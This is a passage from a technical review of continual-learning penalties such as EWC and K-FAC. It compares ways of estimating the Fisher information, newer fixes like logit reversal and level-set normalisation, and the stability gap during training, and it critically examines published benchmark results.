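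Interactions between weights may still matter in larger networks. The low-rank method beat the diagonal by five points on split CIFAR, and by two points with only one sampled direction. ResNet-18 normally includes batch normalisation, which invalidates the K-FAC derivation (see the previous section). Vander Eeckt and Van Hamme used ordinary K-FAC rather than the extended version Lee and colleagues had developed for such networks.

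The largest network in these comparisons is Whisper-small, a speech-recognition model with 244 million weights. On and Beigi trained it briefly on recordings of TED talks, measured the curvature there, and then trained it for 120 steps on recordings of earnings calls. To save memory, they applied K-FAC only to linear layers up to a certain size and used at most 100 rows of activations and gradients per batch. They measured word error rate (lower is better) with five random seeds.

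| Method | Error on the training domain's validation set | Error on other earnings calls |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 31.94 ± 1.73 | 20.68 ± 1.63 |
| Diagonal | 35.23 ± 4.91 | 21.88 ± 2.08 |
| K-FAC | 34.26 ± 3.57 | 21.52 ± 2.17 |

K-FAC did slightly better than the diagonal penalty, but the difference was far from significant (p = 0.73 and 0.80). Training without a penalty did best, though not significantly. On and Beigi describe the second column as a test of retention, but the network never trained on those calls. The calls were the same kind of data as the second task, so learning that task reduced the error on them. The experiment shows that both penalties slow useful learning when there is nothing to protect, but it gives little evidence about which one prevents forgetting better. A test of retention would have measured the error on TED talks after training on the second task.

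McInerney, Kong and colleagues (2021), in *Kronecker Factorization for Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting in Large-scale Medical Entity Linking*, measured forgetting in a language model trained to match medical terms in a text to entries in a standard vocabulary. They trained both a convolutional network and BERT, a widely used transformer, on two of three datasets in sequence, in each of the six possible orders. Each task had its own penalty and anchor. On BERT, the K-FAC penalty reduced forgetting by an average of 51% and the diagonal penalty by 27%.

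The results are less even across individual task orders. With the convolutional network, K-FAC retained more than the diagonal penalty in all six orders, by 7 to 17 points of accuracy on the old task. With BERT, it retained 4 to 26 points more in the four orders that did not begin with MedNorm, a dataset drawn partly from social media. In the two that did, accuracy on MedNorm fell from 91% to below 30% with either penalty, so better curvature within layers was not enough to protect the first task. K-FAC did no better than no penalty in one of these orders and worse than the diagonal in the other. Without these two orders, the average reductions would be about 75% and 38%.

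### Tuning and network size

Almost all these results depend on using old data to choose λ. Ritter and colleagues selected the optimiser, λ and the learning-rate schedule by validation error across all 50 tasks at the end of the sequence. Vander Eeckt and Van Hamme also used validation data from every task. Lee and colleagues object that a continual learner generally cannot do this in practice, because it no longer has the past data. Another reviewer of the online Laplace paper disliked how sensitive its results were to λ, and found it unsatisfying that approximate Bayesian updating did not suffice without this extra parameter.

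Tuning λ makes a comparison fairer in one respect, because it removes errors in the penalty's overall size and leaves the matrix's shape as the main difference. But a tuned comparison doesn't show how either method would perform with a λ chosen in advance, and it can hide a biased derivation, such as the double-counting in EWC.

The comparison also depends on the range of λ searched. Vander Eeckt and Van Hamme tried five values per method, each ten times the last. For the diagonal penalty, they chose the smallest value tried on rotated MNIST and the largest on the five image datasets, the two benchmarks on which K-FAC won by a wide margin. On the five datasets, the network with the diagonal penalty still forgot heavily, with a backward transfer of −9.74 points, so a stronger penalty might have improved it. Ritter and colleagues found a gap of under 3 points between the two penalties on the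 same datasets with a similar network, whereas Vander Eeckt and Van Hamme found 7. On rotated MNIST, the search range is less likely to be a problem, because a weaker penalty would have caused even more forgetting and the network was already learning each new task to about 95% accuracy.

The shape of the penalty also matters more in small networks. With 100 units per layer and 50 unrelated tasks, the diagonal penalty needlessly restricts weight changes in directions that later tasks could have used. A larger network may have enough free directions left for this to matter less.

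A Kronecker-factored penalty requires more memory than a diagonal one on the same network. In the network that Ritter and colleagues used for permuted MNIST, one set of weights and one pair of factors per layer take about 746,000 numbers. A diagonal penalty needs only two numbers per weight, including the weight itself, so it could be used with 300 units per hidden layer instead of 100 and still take less memory. K-FAC might describe the posterior better and still not outperform a diagonal penalty on that larger network.

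## Experiments on how the Fisher information is estimated

Programs compute the Fisher information in at least five ways, and the results can differ by a factor of a hundred or more. The benchmark comparisons did not account for these differences. Tuning λ compensates for any constant factor shared by every weight and every task. The experiments in this section concern the differences that remain.

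### Five estimates of one diagonal

Let $s_i(x,y)$ be the derivative of $\log p(y\mid x,\theta)$ with respect to weight $i$, at the weights learned on the old task. The true Fisher entry for weight $i$ is the average of $s_i(x,y)^2$ over the task's inputs and over labels drawn from the network's predictions. Van de Ven compares five estimates of this entry, for a task with $N$ examples, $C$ classes and batches of $b$ examples.

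| Estimate | Formula for weight $i$ | Gradients to compute |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | $\frac1N\sum_{x}\sum_{y}p(y\mid x)\,s_i(x,y)^2$ | $NC$ |
| Exact on a subset | The same, over $n$ random examples | $nC$ |
| Sampled labels | $\frac1N\sum_{x}s_i(x,\hat y_x)^2$, with $\hat y_x$ drawn from the predictions | $N$ |
| Empirical Fisher | $\frac1N\sum_{(x,y)}s_i(x,y)^2$, with the observed label $y$ | $N$ |
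| Squared mini-batch gradients | $\frac bN\sum_{\mathcal B}\left(\frac1b\sum_{(x,y)\in\mathcal B}s_i(x,y)\right)^2$ | $N/b$, one per batch |

Computing the Fisher information exactly takes a separate gradient for every class of every example, which is a million gradients for 10,000 images and 100 classes. Sampling one label per image from the network's predictions cuts this to 10,000 and leaves the estimate correct on average, but it adds a lot of noise when the network is confident. If the network gives the right class a probability of 99%, the squared gradient for that class's logit (its output before the softmax) is 0.0001 when the sampled label is the right class and 0.98 when it is another class. The average is 0.0099, and 99% of it comes from the 1% of samples that give another class.

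The empirical Fisher needs no sampling because it uses the labels in the data. Chaudhry and colleagues recommended it for EWC in 2018. They argued that the exact Fisher takes too much computation, and that at a good optimum the network's predictions approach the true labels, so the two matrices should behave alike.

### Why libraries square mini-batch gradients

All the estimates except the last need a separate gradient for each example, because they square the gradients before averaging them. PyTorch, the most common deep-learning library, normally returns only the combined gradient of a batch. To get separate gradients, a simple program has to process one example at a time, which is slow. Many programs square the batch gradient instead. Van de Ven found this version in Avalanche and PyCIL, two popular continual-learning libraries, and concludes that it is probably the most common one in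 the field.

To see what it distorts, let the gradients for one weight have mean μ and variance σ² across the examples. Then

$$\text{empirical Fisher}=\mu^2+\sigma^2,\qquad \text{squared mini-batch gradients}\approx\mu^2+\frac{\sigma^2}{b}.$$

If μ is zero, the mini-batch version is the empirical Fisher divided by the batch size, and a λ that is $b$ times larger corrects it completely. This is the case at a minimum of the old task's own loss. (Van de Ven's formula adds up the gradients in a batch instead of averaging them. Most training code uses an averaged loss, as Li, Dangel and colleagues (2025), in *Fishers for Free?*, point out, so its gradient is an average.)

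After the first task, however, training stops where the gradient of the new loss balances that of the penalty, so μ is not zero for the weights that the penalty restrains. For example, with σ = 1 and a batch size of 128, two weights with μ = 0 and μ = 0.2 have empirical Fisher entries of 1 and 1.04, but mini-batch entries of 0.0078 and 0.0478. Changing λ cannot remove this sixfold difference, because it scales both entries equally.

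Squaring batch gradients would be legitimate if the labels were sampled from the network's predictions. For such labels the average gradient is zero for every input, because $\sum_y p(y)\,\nabla\log p(y)=\nabla\sum_y p(y)=0$. Products of gradients from different examples in a batch then average to zero, and multiplying the squared batch gradient by the batch size $b$ gives an unbiased estimate of the Fisher information. Li and colleagues take this result from a 2024 paper by Lin and colleagues. A library could therefore keep its fast batch computation if it sampled labels and multiplied by $b$, but van de Ven's comparison does not include that combination.

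The correction factor can also depend on the network. *Avoid Catastrophic Forgetting with Rank-1 Fisher from Diffusion Models* finds that, in image generators trained to remove noise, the gradients of different examples become nearly parallel when the input is mostly noise. In that case μ is large compared with σ, and the squared batch gradient is already close to the empirical Fisher, so it doesn't need to be corrected by a factor of $b$.

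### Van de Ven's comparison

Van de Ven ran EWC with each estimate on split MNIST and split CIFAR-10, with five tasks of two classes and a separate output head per task. The MNIST network had two hidden layers of 400 units. The CIFAR-10 network was a reduced ResNet-18 that started from random weights. Every version used a single penalty with one anchor. The table gives each version's final accuracy in per cent at its best λ, averaged over 30 random seeds, with standard errors. It also gives how much longer each version took to train than a network with no penalty.

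| Estimate | Split MNIST | Extra time | Split CIFAR-10 | Extra time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 99.12 ± 0.16 | 68 s | 84.91 ± 0.65 | 345 s |
| Exact on 500 examples | 98.93 ± 0.15 | 5 s | 84.57 ± 0.72 | 41 s |
| Sampled labels | 99.12 ± 0.12 | 48 s | 83.77 ± 0.72 | 190 s |
| Empirical Fisher | 99.12 ± 0.12 | 47 s | 83.28 ± 0.77 | 190 s |
| Squared mini-batch gradients | 99.11 ± 0.16 | 5 s | 83.38 ± 0.66 | 40 s |
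| No penalty | 85.41 ± 0.88 | – | 69.53 ± 1.34 | – |

On split MNIST, EWC reaches almost the same best score with the exact Fisher as with the mini-batch version, but the mini-batch version needs a λ orders of magnitude larger. A researcher who used a λ tuned for the exact Fisher with a library's mini-batch version would therefore apply almost no penalty, and could wrongly conclude that EWC doesn't work. Van de Ven warns against reusing λ from another paper for this reason.

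On split CIFAR-10 the exact Fisher did best, and van de Ven regards the differences between versions as significant. The reported errors give weaker support for this, since the gap between the exact and the empirical Fisher is 1.63 points, about 1.6 times its standard error if the runs are independent. Van de Ven also chose each λ by the same test accuracy that the table reports, which slightly inflates the results for every version. All five versions gained at least 13 points over no penalty, so having a penalty mattered far more than how the Fisher was estimated.

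The exact Fisher on 500 examples gave the best trade-off between computation and accuracy. It took as little time as the mini-batch version and scored 1.2 points higher on CIFAR-10. Van de Ven recommends saving computation by using fewer examples rather than by approximating the labels or the squared gradients. With two classes per task, the exact version needs only two gradients per example. Its advantage would shrink with hundreds of classes in one output layer.

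### Importance shrinks as the fit improves

The split MNIST result shows that the estimates can differ greatly in size. Much of the difference comes from how confident the network is on its training data. The formulas from the earlier one-weight classifier also hold for the correct class's logit in a softmax classifier, where $p$ is the probability of that class.

| Confidence in the right class | Empirical Fisher, $(1-p)^2$ | True Fisher, $p(1-p)$ | Ratio |
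|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1 |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.09 | 9 |
| 99% | 0.0001 | 0.0099 | 99 |
| 99.9% | 0.000001 | 0.000999 | 999 |

Chaudhry and colleagues were right that the two matrices approach each other at a good optimum, but only because both approach zero, and their ratio grows without limit. The matrices would agree on average if the network were right about 99% of the time when it is 99% confident. But a large network usually classifies nearly all of its training examples correctly, including those on which it is only 90% confident, so it makes too few errors for the averages to match.

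Kunstner, Hennig and Balles had already argued in the optimisation literature in 2019, from theory and experiments, that the empirical Fisher is a poor substitute for the true Fisher. Van de Ven remarks that this discussion does not seem to have reached continual learning. In linear regression with one weight, input $x$ and unit noise, the Fisher information from an example is $x^2$ whatever the model's error $r$, while the squared gradient used in the empirical Fisher is $r^2x^2$. The empirical Fisher therefore depends on how badly the model fits each example as well as on how much the weight affects the prediction.

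Shrinkage that affects all examples equally is harmless because λ can compensate for it, but uneven shrinkage changes how much examples count relative to each other. An example with 90% confidence counts 10,000 times as much as one with 99.9% confidence in the empirical Fisher, and 90 times as much in the true Fisher. If the network fits task A to 99.9% and task B to 99%, the empirical Fisher gives A's logits 1% of the stiffness of B's, and the true Fisher gives them 10%. An easy task therefore gets little protection against later ones.

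The true Fisher avoids only part of this, because the quadratic penalty still underestimates large changes, as it did for the output biases on disjoint MNIST. For example, if a two-class network has a single logit of $\ln 99\approx4.6$ (99% confidence) and a later task lowers it by 5, the loss rises by 0.91. The penalty with the true Fisher is ½ × 0.0099 × 25 ≈ 0.12, about seven times too small. With the empirical Fisher it is 0.00125, over 700 times too small. No curvature measured at the old weights, including the exact Hessian, can fix this.

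### Reversing the logits

To counter the vanishing gradients, Liu and Chang (2026), in *Elastic Weight Consolidation Done Right for Continual Learning*, multiply every logit by −1 before the softmax, but only when measuring importance. In the two-class case, a 99% probability for the right class becomes 1%, and the squared gradient is (1 − 0.01)² ≈ 0.98 instead of 0.0001, so importance now rises with confidence. They call the method EWC-DR, for "done right".

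Liu and Chang also criticise Memory Aware Synapses (MAS), which rates each weight by how much it changes the size of the network's output. MAS gives high importance to the weights behind a large negative logit, even though a class that is already nearly ruled out barely affects the predictions. They say that reversing the logits avoids this, but it doesn't always. For example, if five classes have logits of 8, 0, 0, 0 and −4 and the first class is correct, the reversal gives the class at −4 95% of the probability and a squared gradient of 0.90, nearly as large as the correct class's 1.00. Liu and Chang assume that a single wrong class rarely dominates the reversed softmax.

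Their main experiments are class-incremental and store no examples from earlier tasks. A ResNet-18 learns either tasks of equal size or one large first task followed by small ones. The table gives percentage accuracy over all classes after the last task, averaged over three runs. Tiny-ImageNet has 200 classes and the other two datasets have 100 each.

| Dataset and sequence | EWC | Online EWC | MAS | EWC-DR |
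|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, 50 classes then 5 × 10 | 14.61 | 29.70 | 35.37 | 50.23 |
| CIFAR-100, 10 × 10 | 10.62 | 17.45 | 23.41 | 29.41 |
| ImageNet-Subset, 50 classes then 10 × 5 | 5.76 | 16.12 | 13.72 | 58.94 |
| ImageNet-Subset, 10 × 10 | 10.60 | 12.78 | 24.36 | 35.02 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, 100 classes then 5 × 20 | 9.74 | 27.02 | 25.53 | 38.24 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, 10 × 20 | 11.42 | 16.77 | 11.56 | 21.46 |

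The gains are very large, up to 53 points, but the EWC scores look like those of a network with no protection against forgetting. With ten equal tasks, a network that has forgotten everything except the last task scores at most 10%, and EWC scores 10.6% to 11.4%. EWC scores 18% to 21% with five equal tasks, where the same limit is 20%, and about 5% with twenty, where it is 5%.

The EWC baseline almost certainly uses squared mini-batch gradients. Liu and Chang built their experiments on PyCIL, one of the libraries in which van de Ven found that version. They describe EWC as their own procedure without the reversal, and their pseudocode squares the gradient of a whole batch, although their formula squares the gradient of each example. So the baseline probably suffers from the division by the batch size as well as from the network's confidence. Reversed gradients avoid the division because every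 example pushes the logit of its correct class in the same direction, which makes their mean large.

For CIFAR-100 images of one class, Liu and Chang report a total importance of 0.219 for that class's output weights under EWC and 41.38 under EWC-DR, about 190 times as much. EWC-DR did best with λ between 10,000 and 20,000 on the ten-task CIFAR-100 sequence. EWC would need a λ of 2 to 4 million to hold those weights as firmly. Liu and Chang show a search over λ only for EWC-DR, their own method, so the table doesn't show whether its penalty is better shaped or just strong enough to have an effect.

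The difference was smaller when a pretrained model learned four tasks in sequence that combine pictures and text. Average accuracy after the last task was 43.0% with EWC and 52.6% with EWC-DR, and the model learned the newest task equally well with both. EWC clearly had some effect on at least part of the sequence, since accuracy on the second task was still 65% after the third, compared with 71% for EWC-DR.

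Choosing better labels does not by itself make EWC work in the class-incremental setting. In *Unbiased Online Curvature Approximation for Regularized Graph Continual Learning*, Yin, Sun and Wu (2025) trained networks to classify the nodes of three large graphs, a few classes at a time, and computed EWC's Fisher with the true label, a sampled label or the most probable label. Average accuracy was 18% for all three on one graph, 11% to 12% on another and 20% to 24% on the third, and accuracy on old tasks fell by 72 to 96 points. They kept λ at 10,000 throughout, so a scale problem may be hiding differences here too.

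Their own method measures the Fisher information at the current weights, on the current task's data, instead of at the old weights. They reason that after the first task the network gives the later classes no probability, which makes the Fisher information nearly singular at the old weights but not at the current ones. Accuracy on the first graph rose to 47%. On the second it stayed at 12% because the network learned little, though it also forgot almost nothing. The method also averages the old and new weights after each task, which accounts for part of the gain.

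### Removing the size of the output gradient

Wiest (2026), in *Improved Elastic Weight Consolidation as an Optimization Constraint for Continual Learning*, starts from a different question: what should training on a new task leave unchanged? Suppose the answer is the loss on each old example. If the weights change by δ, the loss on example $n$ changes by about $g_n^\top\delta$, where $g_n$ is its gradient. Penalising the average squared change gives

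$$\frac{\lambda}{2N}\sum_n (g_n^\top\delta)^2=\frac\lambda2\,\delta^\top\!\left(\frac1N\sum_n g_ng_n^\top\right)\!\delta.$$

The matrix in brackets is the empirical Fisher. The usual EWC term penalises first-order changes in old losses. Wiest argues that it doesn't need to be justified as an approximation of curvature, because the derivation uses no second derivatives, no posterior and no assumption that the network has reached a minimum.

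Under this reading, the flaw is that the penalty nearly vanishes for examples that the network fits well. Let $r_n$ be the gradient of example $n$'s loss with respect to the network's outputs, and let $J_n$ be the matrix of derivatives of the outputs with respect to the weights, so that $g_n=J_n^\top r_n$. The penalty for an example grows with the squared length of $r_n$, which is tiny when the fit is good. This is why importance shrinks in classifiers, and the same happens with any differentiable loss.

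Wiest's alternative is to preserve the outputs themselves, except for changes that leave the loss the same. All the outputs with the same loss as the old output form a surface, called a level set. Near the old output the surface is almost flat and perpendicular to $r_n$, so the squared distance of a changed output from it is $(r_n^\top J_n\delta)^2/\lVert r_n\rVert^2$. Averaging over examples gives the matrix

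$$M=\frac1N\sum_n\frac{g_ng_n^\top}{\lVert r_n\rVert^2+\tau}.$$

Wu and colleagues introduced the same normalisation in 2024 to speed up training. The constant τ prevents division by zero, and Wiest sets it to 1% of the median $\lVert r_n\rVert^2$.

With two classes and 99% confidence, $r_n$ is (−0.01, 0.01), its squared length is 0.0002, and the right class's logit gets a weight of 0.0001/0.0002 = 0.5. If τ were zero, the weight would be 0.5 at any confidence. When a typical example is at 99%, τ halves this weight for an example at 99.9% and cuts it to 1% of 0.5 for one at 99.99%, so extremely well-fitted examples still contribute almost nothing to the penalty.

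Wiest compared the matrices on ImageNet-R, a collection of drawings, paintings and other renditions of ImageNet objects, split into ten tasks of 20 classes. The network was a pretrained vision transformer, and Wiest trained only small matrices added to it (low-rank adaptation, or LoRA). A second test used a language model with 3 billion weights on three tasks from TRACE, a sequence of language tasks. Wiest chose λ on separate validation data, rescaled every diagonal to an average of 1 so that the diagonals could differ only in the relative sizes of their entries, and measured importance on 128 images or 64 texts per task. The table gives the final average score in per cent.

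| Method | ImageNet-R | TRACE |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 28.08 | 56.97 |
| MAS | 46.02 | 56.50 |
| Empirical Fisher | 64.16 | 57.03 |
| Fisher with one sampled label | 64.77 | 57.58 |
| Level-set normalisation | 66.16 | 56.92 |
| Joint training | 81.99 | 63.91 |

On ImageNet-R, normalisation scored 2.00 points higher than the empirical Fisher across ten class orders (95% confidence interval 0.93 to 3.07). On TRACE, the difference was −0.11 points (−1.48 to 1.27). None of the penalties clearly beat plain training on TRACE, so that result is weak evidence about the shape of the penalty.

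The ImageNet-R comparison is careful, but Wiest tried λ values only from 0.01 to 1. The empirical, sampled and normalised versions all did best at 1, so a stronger penalty might have improved any of them, possibly by different amounts.

A broader study by Wiest allowed the search range for λ to grow, but chose λ using the same scores it reports. With λ tuned for each method, EWC-DR scored 56.87% on ImageNet-R, below the empirical Fisher (59.81%) and level-set normalisation (63.32%). This supports the suspicion that much of EWC-DR's advantage over its PyCIL baseline came from scale. The ranking varied by benchmark, though. On an image-segmentation task, where a network labels every pixel, the empirical Fisher scored 9.5%, about the same as no penalty, against 30.8% for EWC-DR and 46.8% for normalisation. In time-series forecasting and image generation, normalisation and the empirical Fisher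 were nearly equal.

Normalisation also helped when some labels were wrong. Wiest trained a small network on 512 points, 5% of which had flipped labels. The mislabelled points contributed 78% of the empirical Fisher's trace, but only 5.4% of the normalised Fisher's. The network fits those points badly, so their gradients are large, and an EWC penalty that uses the empirical Fisher mostly protects the network's behaviour on them. On a CIFAR-100 sequence in which a quarter of the training labels were wrong, accuracy was 27.7% with the empirical Fisher, 46.0% with EWC-DR and 53.2% with normalisation. With clean labels, the three were within 4 points of each other. The true Fisher should also resist label noise because it does not use the observed labels, but this test did not include it.

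### Recycling the optimiser's statistics

Li and colleagues asked whether one needs to compute the Fisher at all. Adam, the most widely used optimiser, already keeps a running average of squared batch gradients for every weight, which it uses to scale its steps:

$$v\leftarrow\beta_2v+(1-\beta_2)\,(\text{batch gradient})^2,\qquad \beta_2=0.999.$$

At the end of a task, this $v$ is an average of squared mini-batch gradients, with the added flaw that some were computed at earlier weights. With the default β₂ of 0.999, the average reaches back about 1,000 steps. (The paper gives 10,000, but a gradient from 1,000 steps back already has only $0.999^{1000} \approx 0.37$ times the weight of the latest one.) In continual learning, Adam's gradients also include the gradient of the penalty unless the code separates the two, so after the first task $v$ depends on the old penalty as well as the new data.

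The table gives task-incremental accuracy in per cent, averaged over five trials. "Fisher" here means the empirical Fisher.

| Benchmark | Fisher | Recycled, rescaled | Recycled, not rescaled | No penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split MNIST | 99.59 | 98.59 | 98.85 | 95.93 |
| Permuted MNIST | 94.55 | 94.47 | 92.05 | 78.17 |
| Split CIFAR-100 | 75.96 | 75.30 | 61.53 | 61.82 |

The recycled statistics did slightly worse than the Fisher on all three benchmarks, although the paper's text describes them as slightly better. Without rescaling, they did no better on split CIFAR-100 than no penalty at all, which is consistent with van de Ven's lesson about λ. The best rescaling factor was the size of the dataset. Li and colleagues acknowledge that they have no formal justification for it and offer it as a starting point for a search. The noise argument above would suggest the batch size instead.

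Results were more mixed in the other settings. On class-incremental permuted MNIST, the recycled version scored 29.6%, against 48.3% with the Fisher and 46.7% with no penalty. Computing the Fisher took about 1,250 seconds for the continual-learning experiments, and recycling took under one, but the Fisher computation used a slow method that handles one example at a time. On split MNIST, Li and colleagues took 332 seconds to compute the Fisher, while van de Ven's exact version on 500 examples added about 5 seconds to a whole run, though on different hardware. Recycling makes more sense when the training data are no longer available, provided someone saved the optimiser's state.

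### Posterior approximations or useful heuristics

Two models with known answers show how far each fix departs from Bayes' rule. The first has two classes, one weight and 1,000 examples, all with input 1. Of these examples, 990 have label 1, so the best weight is $\ln 99$. The second model differs only in having 500 examples of each label, so its best weight is 0. The table gives the precision each method assigns to the weight, summed over the examples, with τ set to zero.

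| Method | Weight fitted at 99% | Weight fitted at 50% |
|---|---|---|
| True Fisher (equal to the Hessian) | 9.9 | 250 |
| Empirical Fisher | 9.9 | 250 |
| Level-set normalisation | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Logit reversal | 970 | 250 |

The true Fisher is the correct Laplace precision, and the empirical Fisher matches it because the model is too simple to fit its ten exceptions. Level-set normalisation makes the posterior for the first weight ten times too narrow and penalises two weights equally although their precisions differ by a factor of 25. Logit reversal ranks these two weights in the wrong order. Neither method's matrix measures the posterior uncertainty of the weights. For regression with a single output, however, Wiest shows that the undamped normalised matrix equals the Gauss–Newton matrix, so normalisation recovers the Laplace penalty in that case.

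A wrong precision can still prevent forgetting better than the true Fisher. If a later task lowers both weights by 5, the average loss rises by 0.86 for the first model and 1.81 for the second, a ratio of about two. The true Fisher gives a ratio of 25, which holds for tiny changes. For this large change, the normalised matrix is closer because it treats the two weights as equally stiff. If both weights instead rise by 5, the ratio is about 45, and the true Fisher is closer. Training on new classes tends to make a network less certain about old examples, which may be why penalties that ignore confidence do well.

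Older alternatives to EWC make a similar compromise. *Unifying Importance Based Regularisation Methods for Continual Learning* (Benzing, 2022) shows that MAS and synaptic intelligence both approximate the square root of the Fisher information, despite their different motivations. Taking the square root would reduce the ratio of 25 to 5. It also loses the probabilistic interpretation, because square roots of precisions, unlike precisions, do not add across tasks.

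Logit reversal is a heuristic, while level-set normalisation is a principled penalty on changes in the network's outputs, though in classification it is no longer an approximate posterior. Wiest accepts this and says the derivation takes the choice of what to preserve as given. Without an approximate posterior, λ no longer serves as a check on the Gaussian, and nothing determines how much each task should count. For instance, rescaling every diagonal to an average of 1 discards the extra weight that Bayes' rule gives to a task with more data.

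The squared mini-batch gradients in common libraries aren't a posterior approximation either, so much of the published evidence on EWC concerns a heuristic too. A comparison of the new penalties with the exact Fisher is missing. Wiest's closest baseline draws one label for each of 128 images, which is very noisy for a confident network. The exact version would have needed up to 25,600 gradients per task on ImageNet-R, which has 200 classes. That is nearly seven times as many as the two passes through the training data needed.

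## Experiments on the path training takes under the penalty

A quadratic penalty changes the loss that training on a new task minimises, so it determines where training should end but not the path it takes. Gradient descent starts at the old weights and moves in the steepest downhill direction at each step, and its path can pass through weights at which the network performs badly on the old task, even if the penalty is exactly right.

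### Forgetting on the way to a good solution

Suppose a network has two weights, $x$ and $y$. Task 1 has the loss $\frac12(x^2+100y^2)$, with its minimum at (0, 0). Task 2 has the loss $\frac12\cdot1000\,(x+y-1)^2$, which depends only on the sum of the weights. The penalty for task 1 is exact because that task's loss is quadratic. The sum of the two losses has its minimum at about (0.99, 0.01), where the network solves task 2 almost perfectly and task 1's loss is only 0.49.

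At the start, the penalty's gradient is zero and task 2's gradient pushes both weights equally. With very small steps, gradient descent therefore first goes to about (0.51, 0.45), where task 1's loss is about 10. It then moves along the line $x+y\approx1$ to the minimum. Testing the network only at the end of the task would miss this high loss on task 1.

In a demonstration of this kind by Kao and colleagues, task 1 has its minimum at (3, −6), with curvatures of 1 and 5.5 along two perpendicular directions. Task 2 has its minimum at (3, 6), with curvatures of 2 and 5.5 along its own pair of directions. Gradient descent on the exact posterior forgot task 1 for a while and then recovered.

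The next experiment added a dip to task 2's loss, which made that loss non-convex and gave the combined loss two local minima. The network still performs well on task 1 at one minimum but forgets it at the other, and gradient descent converged to the one where it forgets. The penalty for task 1 was still exact, so a more accurate curvature matrix could not have helped.

### The stability gap

Larger networks show the same temporary forgetting. *Continual evaluation for lifelong learning* (De Lange, van de Ven and Tuytelaars, 2022) tested networks after every training step instead of only at the end of each task. On a class-incremental sequence of 20 image-classification tasks, a network that replayed old examples ended with an average accuracy of 32.9%. But the lowest accuracy on each old task along the way averaged 0.5%.

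They call this dip and recovery the stability gap and found it in replay methods, in methods that train the network to keep its old outputs, and in weight penalties, including EWC. They argue that it occurs because the part of the gradient that protects old tasks is weak when a new task starts. For a quadratic penalty, this part is exactly zero at the anchor.

In *Two Complementary Perspectives to Continual Learning*, Hess, Tuytelaars and van de Ven (2023) tested whether a perfect objective would remove the stability gap. They trained on all the data from all tasks so far, and accuracy on the first task still fell sharply whenever a new task began. *Exploring the Stability Gap in Continual Learning* (2024) cites reports of the same dip in language models during continued pre-training and in joint training on tasks from the same distribution, so conflict between tasks is not the only cause.

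The gap does not always appear. Hess and colleagues saw no clear dip when they trained on natural images for a single pass, with batches of 10 and a learning rate of 0.01. Their other runs used several passes, larger batches and a learning rate of 0.1, so it's unclear which of these differences mattered.

They also tried to improve the training path with the gradient projection from Lopez-Paz and Ranzato's Gradient Episodic Memory (GEM). GEM compares each proposed update with the gradient on stored old examples and removes any part of the update that would raise the old loss. Adding the projection to replay raised final accuracy on rotated MNIST from 91.9% to 93.7% but cut it from 48.6% to 23.9% on a domain-incremental version of CIFAR-100. A variant that needs less computation, because it uses one average gradient for all old tasks, made almost no difference.

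In the two-weight example, GEM would not change the first step, because task 1's gradient is zero at the anchor, but the curvature there shows that moving along $y$ would harm task 1.

### A trust region measured by the old precision

Kao and colleagues use that curvature to choose each step, in a method they call natural continual learning (NCL). Let ℓ be the new task's log-likelihood, μ the anchor and Λ the precision matrix from the old tasks. Training maximises

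$$\ell(\theta)-\tfrac12(\theta-\mu)^\top\Lambda(\theta-\mu),$$

whose gradient is $\nabla\ell-\Lambda(\theta-\mu)$. Ordinary gradient ascent takes the step δ that improves this objective most, to first order, among all steps of the same length. NCL measures the length with the old precision instead:

$$\max_\delta\;\left[\nabla\ell-\Lambda(\theta-\mu)\right]^\top\delta\quad\text{subject to}\quad\tfrac12\delta^\top\Lambda\delta\le r^2.$$

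At the anchor, $\frac12\delta^\top\Lambda\delta$ is the Laplace estimate of how much the step raises the old tasks' loss. The constraint keeps the step within a "trust region", where this estimate is at most $r^2$. (The paper prints the problem as a minimisation, but its objective is a log posterior, which training has to maximise.) With a Lagrange multiplier η for the constraint, setting the derivative with respect to δ to zero gives

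$$\nabla\ell-\Lambda(\theta-\mu)-\eta\Lambda\delta=0.$$

Multiplying by $\Lambda^{-1}$ and writing γ for $1/\eta$ gives the update

$$\theta\leftarrow\theta+\gamma\left[\Lambda^{-1}\nabla\ell-(\theta-\mu)\right].$$

The first term in the brackets divides the new task's gradient by the old curvature in each direction, so the weights move quickly in directions that have little effect on the old tasks' loss and slowly in directions that have a large effect. The second term pulls the weights back towards the anchor at the same rate in every direction. The update is zero exactly when $\nabla\ell=\Lambda(\theta-\mu)$, which is also when the penalised objective has zero gradient. NCL and ordinary gradient descent on that objective therefore have the same possible end points and differ only in how they get there. Strictly, γ should change at every step to keep the update within the radius $r$, but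 in practice it is a fixed learning rate, so the step size is not capped.

In the two-weight example, $\Lambda^{-1}$ multiplies the push on $x$ by 1 and the push on $y$ by 0.01. With small steps, the weights move in a straight line from (0, 0) to (0.99, 0.01), and task 1's loss never rises above its final value of 0.49. In the non-convex demonstration, NCL reached the minimum that preserves task 1, but this is one constructed case, and NCL is not guaranteed to reach the better minimum for every loss.

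The update resembles natural gradient descent, which multiplies the gradient by the inverse Fisher information of the data the network is currently learning. Khawand and Colliaux (2026), in *Natural Gradient Descent for Online Continual Learning*, used K-FAC this way on image streams that the network sees only once. With 10,000 stored examples, this raised the final accuracy of replay on CIFAR-100 from 21.8% to 23.9%. They use the matrix to speed up learning and the stored examples to protect the old tasks. NCL's matrix describes the old tasks, so it needs to be computed only once per task.

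### Projection without a pull back to the anchor

Several methods change the gradient without adding a penalty. They use the fact that changing a layer's weights $W$ by $\Delta W$ leaves its output for an old input $a$ unchanged if $\Delta W a=0$. Orthogonal weight modification (OWM; Zeng and colleagues, 2019) adds a small constant α to the diagonal of the old inputs' covariance matrix and multiplies the gradient by the inverse of the result, which almost removes the part that would change old outputs. Duncker and colleagues (2020) extended this to recurrent networks in a method known as DOWM, which uses a second matrix to protect the patterns of activity the weights produce. Saha and colleagues (2021) replaced the gradual shrinking of the gradient with a hard cut-off between protected and free directions.

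Kao and colleagues show that OWM and DOWM multiply the gradient by an approximation to $\Lambda^{-1}$. OWM uses roughly $A^{-1}$, K-FAC's inverse factor for a layer's inputs, but replaces $G^{-1}$, the inverse factor for the outputs, with the identity matrix. It therefore treats all of the layer's outputs as equally important.

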